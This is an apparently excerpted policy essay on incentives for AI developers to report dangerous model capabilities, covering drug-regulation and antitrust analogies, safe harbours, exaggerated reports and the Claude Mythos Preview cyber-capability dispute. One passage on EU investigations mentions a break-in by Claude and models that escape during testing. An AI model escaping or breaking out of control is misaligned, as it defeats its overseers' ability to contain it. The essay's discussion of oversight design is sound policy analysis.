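When two developers make the same discovery within days of each other, naming only one is somewhat arbitrary. *First Ideas* (Fromer, 2026) makes a related criticism of intellectual property law, arguing that what society treats as "first" can obscure people who came earlier. Security researchers have sometimes avoided the problem by sharing credit. Three teams independently found Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have had access to. One team reported it months before the others, but all three received credit when the flaw became public in January 2018.

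Sharing credit could encourage developers to wait, as in the 56 to 44 example. To avoid this, an authority could share credit only between reports that arrive within, say, 30 days of each other and before any restriction or public warning. Because the first report is sealed, a developer that waits cannot know whether the 30 days have started. A developer that reports only after hearing about the danger would get nothing. This would also address the copying problem that Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe, since the authority would have proof of what each developer knew before the news came out.

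Credit should also depend on outside confirmation. The developer would hold its place from the time of its first report, as with a marker in antitrust, but would lose it if testers could not reproduce the result. Waiting six weeks for confirmation would do an honest developer little harm if the credit would stay sealed for several months anyway.

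## Could extra time or regulatory relief be the reward?

An authority with power over AI models can save developers time, which they probably value more than public credit. It could let the first developer to report a dangerous capability return to the market sooner, face fewer audits or, if the law allowed, avoid some lawsuits. These rewards require no public money, though they usually leave someone else worse off.

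### What an authority could grant

| Reward for the first reporter | What it is worth | Who pays | Does it loosen control over the reported model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer deadline to install safeguards | Revenue from the extra days | The public, through added risk | Yes |
| Earlier slot for review | Time saved in the queue | Rivals further back | No, if the tests stay the same |
| Faster review of a different product | Earlier sales of that product | Other applicants, if reviewers are short of time | No, if the products are really separate |
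| Lighter routine audits | Fees and staff time | The public, through weaker oversight | Probably |
| Protection from liability | Depends on which claims it covers | Possibly victims | Not directly, but the developer may take less care |
| Short period as the only seller of a safeguarded version | Customers who would have gone to rivals | Customers and rivals | Not directly, but the developer may rush its safeguards |

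A longer deadline is easy to value. Suppose the first developer to report has 90 days to install safeguards while its model stays on sale, and every other developer has 60. If the first developer's model earns $10 million a day, the extra 30 days bring in $300 million. The reward is largest for the most widely used models, where a dangerous capability could also do the most harm.

An earlier slot matters only if there is a queue. Suppose four developers need clearance for their safeguards, and the authority checks one model at a time and takes four weeks for each. The first developer can return after four weeks and the last after 16, so going first saves up to 12 weeks. That is twice the delay that Amodei called "very substantial". But a developer nine months ahead of its rivals would gain nothing from an earlier slot, because no rival would be waiting for clearance.

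Lighter audits would be a much smaller reward. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an outside assessment of the largest developers at least every six months. Letting the reporter skip every second assessment would hardly offset a pause, and it would reduce scrutiny of a company that has just found a dangerous capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An authority could more safely excuse the reporter from duplicate paperwork.

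A period as the only seller could be the most valuable reward on the list. Suppose a developer reports that its model can break into computer networks, then builds a version that only vetted security teams can use. If no one else could sell a similar product for 60 days, the developer could sign up banks and hospitals before any rival. But the authority would be keeping rivals' products off the market even if they were equally safe, and some hospitals might have to pay more or go without. The developer would also have a reason not to share its safeguards.

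### Should relief ever touch the reported capability?

An authority could rule that no reward may loosen control over the reported capability. The developer might get faster review of something else, but no extra time to use the dangerous model without safeguards. The main argument for this rule is that a reward that leaves the danger in place would undo part of the report's benefit. Without the rule, officials would also have to negotiate how much risk to accept, quickly and with a company that knows the model better than they do.

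The strongest argument against the rule is that a model also stays in use if nobody reports it, possibly for much longer. Suppose an unreported model would stay in dangerous use for 300 days, and that without a reward there is a 20% chance of a report, which would stop it immediately. The expected period of dangerous use is then 240 days. If the authority offers 30 days of grace and the chance of a report rises to 60%, the expected period falls to 138 days. In this example, the offer reduces expected dangerous use as long as it raises the chance of a report above about 22%.

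However, a day of use is a poor measure of some dangers. One person needs to obtain instructions for a biological weapon only once, and a developer that releases its model for download during the grace period cannot take it back. The comparison also leaves out other rewards the authority might offer. If another reward of equal value would raise the chance of a report just as much, the grace period adds risk for no benefit.

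Hospitals and other customers may need time to replace a model they depend on. This is a good reason to withdraw models gradually, but it applies to every developer's customers, so it does not justify giving the first reporter more time than other developers.

The rule is also harder to apply to AI than to drugs, because a company's chatbot, coding assistant and research tools may all run on versions of one model. A definition in the FRONTIER Act could help. Unless the order provided otherwise, an emergency order under the bill would also cover any model made by modifying the restricted one, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. An authority could refuse relief for any model within that definition. A developer with only one model family would then have no use for a faster review unless it could sell the right to someone else.

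On balance, the strict rule seems right where a single misuse could cause irreversible harm, and a sensible default elsewhere. The rule can still allow an earlier review slot, since the developer would still need the safeguards and the authority would only check them sooner.

### Vouchers for faster drug review

American drug regulation already rewards companies for developing one drug by speeding up the review of another. In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher to encourage companies to develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases. It later extended the program to rare children's diseases and threats such as anthrax. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher, which cuts the Food and Drug Administration's target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. The evidence needed for approval stays the same. Ridley (2017) notes in *Priorities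 for the Priority Review Voucher* that the company can sell its voucher, so the second drug can belong to a different company.

Companies pay a lot for those four months. *FDA’s Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 31 vouchers by September 2019. Companies had sold 17 of them, at known prices from $67.5 million to $350 million, though sales after February 2017 brought $80 million to $130 million. Prices have since risen. BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M* reports a sale by Jazz Pharmaceuticals in 2025 at that price. Salgaller's *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV* (2026) reports that two companies agreed to sell another for $205 million in February 2026.

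The vouchers have had much less effect on research. GAO found three studies that reached conclusions about it:

- A 2017 study found no increase in new tropical-disease drugs entering clinical trials.
- A 2018 study found that 25 of 26 drugs against weapons and similar threats already had public support, so other incentives might work better.
- A 2019 study found no increase in new drugs for rare children's diseases, but drugs already in early trials became more likely to advance to the next stage.

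All seven drug companies that GAO consulted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called the voucher pivotal. Companies that receive vouchers have an interest in keeping them, so the studies deserve more weight than the companies' statements.

These results are discouraging, but reporting a capability finding is different from developing a drug. GAO cites an industry estimate that a new drug takes more than a decade and costs $2.6 billion on average. A voucher worth $100 million covers about 4% of that cost. A developer with a capability finding has already done the research and only has to decide whether to report it. The 2019 result is perhaps the most relevant, since it suggests a voucher can advance work a company has already started.

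Vouchers also reward companies that would have acted anyway. Some of the winning drugs were already on sale abroad, and others earn a lot without the voucher. Liu and colleagues studied 36 voucher-winning drugs for rare children's diseases. Among those with revenue figures, average worldwide sales were $363 million in the first year after approval and $850 million in the third, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation.

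This could become expensive for AI. Suppose developers make 100 capability findings and would report 70 of them without a reward. If a reward worth $100 million per report raises that to 80, the authority gives out $8 billion in rewards for ten additional reports, or $800 million for each additional report.

Companies that use vouchers pay a fee, about $2.5 million in 2019, but vouchers may also burden other applicants. The FDA told GAO that its staff must do significant work in a compressed time when a voucher is used, sometimes at the expense of public health priorities. It had called for an end to the vouchers in 2016 (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*). However, vouchers accounted for less than 1% of its reviews in any year up to 2018.

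An AI authority would probably have fewer reviewers and a shorter queue, so one voucher could disrupt it more. It would also have an incentive to keep ordinary reviews slow, because a voucher is worthless if everyone gets a quick answer. American developers do not generally need federal approval to release a model, so there is no official review to speed up. VandeHei's account of the government quietly rejecting unreleased models suggests an unofficial one, but nobody would pay much for a faster review under secret rules.

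A promised reward can also disappear. Congress let the voucher programme for rare children's diseases lapse in late 2024 and restored it in February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reports that the programme now runs until at least 2029. During the lapse, companies could still use vouchers they had already earned. An AI authority should likewise guarantee rewards that developers have already earned, since a developer won't report in exchange for something that the next Congress might cancel.

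### Six more months for testing a drug in children

Another American scheme rewards companies for test results. Companies often tested drugs only on adults, so doctors had to guess the right dose for a child. Since 1997, a company that studies a drug in children at the Food and Drug Administration's request can keep generic copies off the market for another six months. The extension applies to the company's existing patents and other exclusive rights if at least nine months of them remain, according to *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*.

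The company earns the extension even if the studies show that the drug does not work in children. The authority wants the findings whatever they are, which makes the scheme a closer parallel to capability reporting than the voucher, which requires a successful drug.

But the amount a company earns from the extension depends little on the value of the information. Jennifer Li of Duke University and colleagues estimated in 2007 what nine drugs had earned from it. The median cost of the studies was about $12 million and the median net return about $134 million, but net returns ranged from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $508 million. A company gains most by testing a drug that already sells well to adults, whether or not many children need it. Patients and insurers pay for the extension because they wait six more months for a cheaper version.

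An exclusive sales period for an AI developer would have the same weakness. A small company might earn almost nothing for a finding about biological weapons, while a large company could earn a great deal for a minor finding about hacking. The value of a fixed sum, or of a voucher that the developer could sell, would depend less on the developer's size.

### 180 days for the first generic

The US system for generic drugs rewards being first more directly. Under a 1984 law, a company can apply to sell a generic copy before the original's patents expire if it argues that those patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. The first company to do so gets 180 days in which the Food and Drug Administration will not approve later applications that challenge the same patents. The Supreme Court noted in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that this period can be worth several hundred million dollars.

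The 180-day exclusivity is incomplete because the maker of the original drug can sell its own unbranded copy during that period. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2011 that such copies reduce the first applicant's revenue by 40% to 52%. Similarly, if an AI developer were promised a period as the only seller, rivals might still be able to offer a close substitute.

A more serious problem is that the first applicant can earn money by staying off the market. The 180 days normally begin when it starts selling, and the FDA can't approve later applicants until they end. The maker of the original drug can therefore delay much of its competition by settling with the first applicant. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission estimated that settlements with a payment delayed generic drugs by nearly 17 months more, on average, than settlements without one, and cost American consumers $3.5 billion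 a year.

In one extreme case, four generic companies applied to sell versions of the sleep-disorder drug Provigil on the first possible day in December 2002 and shared first-applicant status. Provigil's maker, Cephalon, sued them for patent infringement, then paid them more than $300 million in total to drop their challenges and stay off the market until April 2012. The Commission called this illegal, and in 2015 Teva, which had bought Cephalon, agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle the case.

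Congress tried to fix the problem in 2003 by making first applicants forfeit their exclusivity if they wait too long to sell. But part of the deadline depends on a court ruling about the patent, and a settlement can prevent that ruling. In *Actavis* the Supreme Court held that paying a generic company to stay off the market can violate antitrust law, although courts must judge each settlement on its facts.

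An AI developer with an exclusive right to sell a safeguarded model could misuse that right in a similar way. If its 60 days began only at launch, the developer could delay the launch, perhaps because an older model was still profitable, and keep every rival's safeguarded version off the market. An authority that offered this reward should fix the start and end dates in advance, so that the period runs whether or not the developer is ready to launch.

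### Two reports on the same day

Representatives of generic drug companies used to camp outside the FDA's office, some for more than three weeks, to be the first to apply. In 2003 the FDA, and then Congress, ended the queues by treating every company that applied on the first day as first. An AI authority could do the same. An antitrust-style marker would still record when each report arrived, but a difference of a few hours would not decide who received the reward.

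The authority would then have to choose between drawing lots, splitting the reward and paying each tied developer in full. The choice affects whether anyone reports. In the earlier example of two developers with the same finding, a restriction costs each of them 100 and the reward is 40. If tied developers draw lots or split the reward, each should report only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to report. If each gets the full 40, the threshold falls to 60%.

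To reach 60% by splitting, the authority would need a reward of about 57. It would then give out less if both report, 57 instead of 80, but more if only one does. The choice depends partly on how often the authority expects ties.

How an authority can handle a tie also depends on the type of reward. It can give two developers a voucher each, or excuse both from some paperwork. If they tie for the first review slot, it could draw lots, or hire more reviewers and check both models at the same time. Two developers can also share a period of exclusive sales, as generic drug companies do. Competition between them would make the reward smaller for each developer and less expensive for customers.

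If both get the full reward, two developers that know about each other's finding could agree to report together three months later, confident that neither would lose anything by waiting. The authority should therefore let developers share first place only if their test records show that they reported promptly after making the finding.

### Protection from liability

A developer may fear lawsuits as much as restrictions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It suggests modelling the safe harbour on similar provisions in environmental and financial regulation, and combining it with legal penalties for companies that negligently or deliberately misreport.

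The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy offers regulatory relief for self-reporting. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. It can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

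A safe harbour could stop claimants from using an AI developer's report against it, while still letting them sue if its model injured them and prove their case with other evidence. Or it could shield the developer from liability for the harm itself, so that claimants could not recover any of their losses. This broader protection is worth far more to a developer, but it weakens the developer's reason to install good safeguards after reporting. Under ACPERA, the company that confessed must still pay for actual losses but not treble damages, a compromise that would also suit AI.

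Brundage and colleagues are wary of protecting developers. They instead propose a safe harbour for outside auditors and researchers, who may have far less money than the companies they examine and could be sued over an honest but damaging result. It would also stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts for legitimate testing. Researchers would have to follow disclosed rules, disclose their results responsibly and avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information. They would not have blanket immunity, so in a dispute they would have to show that they had met these conditions.

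Brundage and colleagues take no general position on legal shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for a shallow audit. They also want to avoid leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

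The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers legal protection that it doesn't offer to developers that report their own models. A verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the claimant had clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Somebody who lost only property could not sue the verifier. Developers could report confidentially, but state attorneys general, who can bring lawsuits, could choose to receive the reports.

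The protection could matter as much as a prize. In the earlier example where the developer did better to stay quiet, reporting led to a net loss of 70 and silence to an expected loss of 40. If lawsuits made up 40 of the developer's losses from reporting, a safe harbour that removed that risk would cut the net loss to 30, and the developer would report without any other reward.

A safe harbour should probably be open to every developer that reports in good faith. If it protected only the first to report, the second would have a new reason to hide its finding, and the authority would lose evidence about how widely the capability had spread. A developer should lose the protection if it falsified results, withheld relevant tests or ignored a deadline for safeguards. Kolt and colleagues suggest a penalty for negligent misreporting, but this needs more care because a developer that reports within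 days will sometimes be wrong. The authority could judge an early report by whether the developer was honest about its uncertainty.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. This incentive would not depend on reporting first. A developer that wanted its rivals' warnings and safeguards would have to join, and the authority would not have to relax any rules to persuade it.

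### Investigations after disclosure

Developers in Europe may soon find that disclosure offers little protection. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over security incidents that both companies had disclosed. The incidents were OpenAI's July break-in and a similar one by Anthropic's Claude. The investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

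The Commission's AI Office made those requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of a Euronews report. The companies may still avoid a fine. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers models that escape during testing. Stanciuc writes that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly.

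The incidents were not capability findings. Even a generous safe harbour might exclude them, just as the American environmental policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. It would be strange if a company could avoid all questions about a break-in by announcing it first.

Still, a company lawyer deciding whether to report a test result may not find the distinction very reassuring. A 3% fine on yearly sales of $30 billion would be $900 million, more than four times the recent price of a drug voucher. A safe harbour in American law also would not bind the European Commission. A developer that sells worldwide would need similar promises from several governments, or at least an assurance that the authority receiving its report would not pass it to the others for use in a penalty case.

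## Would a reward invite exaggerated reports?

A reward for reporting dangerous capabilities would encourage developers to file reports, some of which would be wrong. A false report could take useful products off the market, waste testers' time and make officials slower to believe the next warning. The authority would need to keep the reward small enough, and check reports well enough, that developers do not gain by lying. It would also need to avoid punishing developers that report a sincere concern and turn out to be mistaken.

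### Mistakes, publicity and rivals

Some inaccurate reports are honest mistakes. A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers during training, or because the test leaves out the hardest part of the real task. A developer that reports within days has little time to rule out these explanations.

A developer may also overstate its finding for publicity, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. It can do this without writing anything false. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 3 out of 10 attempts. A developer could report that result as a 30% success rate or, if the attempts are independent, as a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

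Finally, a developer may exaggerate so that the authority will restrict its rivals. A trigger makes this possible, since without one a report would not lead to restrictions. But a developer might also send in an accurate report for the same reason, and the public would still benefit. The authority should therefore judge a report by its evidence, whatever it suspects about the motive.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

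A company might want a restriction that also applies to itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive its rivals out of business. The predator loses money now and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they cut their output, and it can immediately raise its price or take some of their customers. This can work even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as one method, because a standard can shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

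In their model, one dominant company sets the price and many small rivals follow it. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by M. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

M ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)).

Here s is the dominant company's market share, e measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and f measures how strongly the rivals increase their output. The rule is profitable for the dominant company if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

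For example, suppose s is 60%, e is 0.5 and f is 1. The price then rises by M divided by 2.25. A rule that costs rivals $9 a unit raises the price by $4, so the dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than $4 a unit.

A pause on AI models is different from a cost per unit, but it can also hurt some companies more than others. A developer that has already built strict safeguards loses little if its report forces everyone to build them. A developer with large sales can survive a freeze on training more easily than a start-up. A developer that is behind may gain from a cap that stops only the leader.

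Equal treatment does not always remove the motive either. Salop and Scheffman found that even an equal rise in everyone's costs can increase an industry's profits if newcomers cannot easily enter and customers have few alternatives. AI customers have some alternatives, including foreign models and open-weight models that an American restriction may not reach. These alternatives reduce what a developer can gain from restrictions on its American rivals.

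### A ceiling on the reward

Simple algebra can illustrate how large the reward could get before lying becomes profitable. Suppose a developer is considering a false report. Let v be the chance that a review catches it, and F the penalty if it does. Let g be what the developer gains when the authority restricts its rivals, c what the developer loses from the restriction, and R the reward. For now, assume that the restriction and the reward both come only after the review.

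If the review misses the lie, the developer receives R + g − c. If the review catches it, the developer pays F. Lying fails to pay when

(1 − v)(R + g − c) − vF ≤ 0, which is the same as R ≤ c − g + vF ÷ (1 − v).

Suppose c is 100, g is 60, v is 0.5 and F is 40. The ceiling on the reward is then 80.

The reward also has to be large enough that honest developers will report. If a developer would lose 100 from the restriction, would gain nothing from its rivals' restriction, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will report, it needs a reward of at least 50, by the condition derived earlier, R ≥ (1 − q)c. The authority can therefore choose any reward from 50 to 80.

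This range depends heavily on the chance that the review catches a lie. If that chance falls to 0.2, the ceiling falls to 50 and only a reward of exactly 50 works. If it rises to 0.8, the ceiling is 200.

The range also disappears if a developer gains enough from the restriction on its rivals. With v back at 0.5, raising g from 60 to 120 lowers the ceiling to 20, which is too little for the honest developer. If g is 150, the ceiling is below zero, so a developer would profit from lying even without a reward. The authority would then have to improve its checks, increase the penalty or change the restriction.

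The review will probably catch lies about some dangers more easily than others. Testers can watch a model break into a copy of a computer network, but they cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon with the model's help. They have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether the model can answer an expert's questions about laboratory work. The reward that avoids inviting exaggeration may therefore be smaller for biological findings, although those are among the reports the authority would most want to receive.

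### Suspicious transactions

Even honest reports can do harm if there are too many of them. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) studies the reports that banks send to governments about possible money laundering. Governments fine banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be criminal, but not for reporting innocent ones, so a cautious bank reports too much. If it reports every transaction, investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

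A bank will report even an ordinary-looking transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose that a report costs $50, that one in 1,000 ordinary-looking transactions is criminal, and that investigators would find one in ten of the criminal ones even without a report. The expected fine is then one ten-thousandth of the full fine, so the bank reports every transaction once the full fine is above $500,000.

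Takáts therefore recommends lower fines as the harm from the crime increases. A government that takes money laundering more seriously investigates more transactions itself, which already puts pressure on the bank. If investigators would now discover one in five cases, a fine of $250,000 is enough to make the bank report everything.

The American figures in Takáts (2006), an earlier version of the article, fit his theory fairly well. The US Treasury's financial crime agency raised its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything.

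However, prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators turning to terrorism after 2001, and nobody knows exactly how much money criminals launder. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) offers more encouraging evidence from Italy, comparing the reports that banks filed before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so pressure to report can evidently produce useful information as well as noise.

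An AI authority would receive far fewer reports than a financial crime agency, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. But each report could take a team of specialists several weeks to check. If the authority can check six reports at once and receives 20, a report on a truly dangerous model may have to wait while specialists check minor ones.

Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, so they would send only reports worth reading. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. A fee might suit an AI authority that accepted reports from anyone, but it makes less sense for the leading developers. A fee large enough for them to notice would mostly discourage reports from companies that already had reasons to keep quiet.

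### The end of curl's bug bounty

A more recent example is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in the software, but stopped at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the money had tempted people to invent flaws, which led to "overload and abuse".

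People had been using AI to write convincing reports about flaws that did not exist, and volunteers spent hours checking them. The software news site LWN describes what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried before giving up on the bounty. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

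The quality of reports then improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the made-up reports had practically stopped by April, and around 15% to 16% of all reports described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws and the project had changed how it received reports.

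Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports either. In April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In a later post, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one a day and that he spent almost all his time on them. Most were accurate, but the project still has to check accurate reports and then fix the flaws.

AI developers are easier to hold responsible than curl's reporters were, because an authority would know who they were and they could not open new accounts after a ban. But they have much more to gain from a report than a bounty hunter does, and they have the resources to make a weak report look thorough.

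### Leniency for almost everyone

Antitrust authorities have had a related problem, in which generous rewards produce impressive numbers but less deterrence. *Challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (Marvão, 2018) describes Marvão's research on European cartels, done partly with Giancarlo Spagnolo. Of the companies that the European Commission convicted between 1998 and October 2014, 52% had their fines reduced for cooperating. The share rose from 14% in 1999 to 82% in 2013, and the average reduction rose from 23% in 1998 to 61% in 2012. Marvão and Spagnolo called this trend "leniency inflation".

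An authority that rewards nearly everyone can convict many companies and look successful, but companies that expect a large discount whenever they are caught have less reason to avoid cartels. Marvão also found that companies with several cartel convictions received larger reductions than others, which suggests they may have learned how to use the system. Some of these companies may instead have decided to clean up their business, then found and reported several old cartels at once.

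She also describes how a company could exploit an American policy that links leniency across products. The company may have reason to form a cartel in a less valuable product and then confess to it, because doing so makes a conviction in its more valuable cartel less likely. An AI developer could similarly report a minor hacking skill to win a reward and a reputation for openness, while saying nothing about a more serious skill.

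An AI authority should therefore measure its success by how many findings outsiders confirm rather than how many reports it receives. It should also publish how often a report leads to a new safeguard.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

No AI authority has offered a first-to-report reward, so nobody knows how often developers would abuse one. But when Anthropic publicly claimed a dangerous capability in 2026, critics accused it of exaggerating for its own benefit. On 7 April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software first (Anthropic, 2026).

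Some independent experts thought this was sensible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others were unconvinced. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he accepted an offer to have someone scan curl with the model. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team examined them for several hours and found one real vulnerability of low severity, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

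Critics also pointed out that the programme could benefit the large companies in it. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that it might even break antitrust law, because those companies could secure their products before smaller rivals got access to the model, and because members were sharing technical information with each other. She also recalled that OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the model's release. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, or may only have been cautious about something it could not yet measure.

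Singh suggested that the companies ask the Department of Justice to review the arrangement, so officials could examine whether the security reasons for restricting the model were justified. Such a review would be a useful check on a capability report too, since a developer that exaggerates a danger may also use the claim to justify an exclusive deal.

By May the doubts were common. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked overblown, but also that the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. A company whose warning leads to rules for everyone may gain from those rules even if it never asked for a reward. In September, Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made this charge more generally. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern about AI was probably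 sincere, but argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares.

Still, a warning can hurt the company that gives it. Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, AI stocks fell and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. In April, Anthropic also gave up sales by not releasing its model widely. It may have expected the publicity to be worth more than the lost sales, but nobody outside the company can compare the two.

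### What outside testers found

Part of the dispute was about evidence that others could check. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks and described the model as a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at such tasks. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits.

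In June, Epoch AI published a review of all the public evidence it could find. The group looked separately at two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a weakness in software, and developing an exploit means working out how to use that weakness to make the software misbehave.

The group combined the results of about fifteen exploit tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Several tests were also too easy to distinguish between models that both scored near the maximum.

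The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought the main improvement might be that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

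The curl result is consistent with this. Stenberg's team had already fixed two to three hundred bugs found with the help of other AI tools, so there was less left for Mythos Preview to discover. The result is a poor guide to what the model would find in less carefully searched software.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's capabilities "aren't just 'hype'". Anthropic was right about exploits, but it is unclear whether it was right about a leap in finding flaws. An authority that had to call the whole announcement true or false would have treated somebody unfairly. It would do better to ask developers for separate claims: what the model did, how often it succeeded, how much help and computing power it had, and how an older model did under the same conditions. The authority could then confirm the claim about exploits and leave the claim about finding flaws open.

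### Repeating the test

The most direct protection against exaggeration is for outsiders to repeat the test. They should have access to the same model, write some of their own tasks, and test an older model on the same budget. Otherwise the result may be as uncertain as Project Glasswing's, where nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the new model and how much from the extra effort.

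Failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the outsiders may be worse at getting the model to perform, particularly if they have had it for only a week. The developer should have a chance to demonstrate its result to them on tasks it has not seen. If the model succeeds only on the developer's own tasks, the result probably depends on something other than the claimed capability.

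Testing also has to be fast. Epoch AI published its review 65 days after Anthropic's announcement. Two weeks later, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely downloadable models had made the debate irrelevant. Epoch AI had to work from public evidence, so an official team with access to the model should be able to finish sooner.

### Evaluators inside the company

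Embedded evaluators could speed up the review and make deception harder. In Amodei's proposal, they would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, and would report incidents. They might know about a finding before the company reported it. They could also tell the authority if the company had run a test 20 times and submitted only the best result, which an outsider repeating the test might never discover.

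Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside some banks. Karpf objects that banks admit those officials because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that legal backing to become too close to the company. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, he thinks many will eventually apply for a job there. If the company pays them as much as the engineers, they will depend on it for their income. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

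This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluators, but much less so to government-appointed ones. The authority could pay them from a charge on all developers, move them between companies every year or two, and stop them from working for a company soon after evaluating it. It would probably have to pay well above normal government salaries.

Even a loyal embedded evaluator might miss exaggeration that helps the whole company. After a year there, the evaluator may share the company's view of which risks matter most. The authority should therefore have embedded evaluators check the records and a separate team repeat the test.

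### Restrictions that end unless testers confirm the danger

An authority may need to act before the review is finished, because waiting could leave a dangerous model in use. But if a report restricts rivals immediately, a developer that lied can benefit until the review ends. The authority could reduce this benefit by making the restriction expire on a set date unless testers have confirmed the danger.

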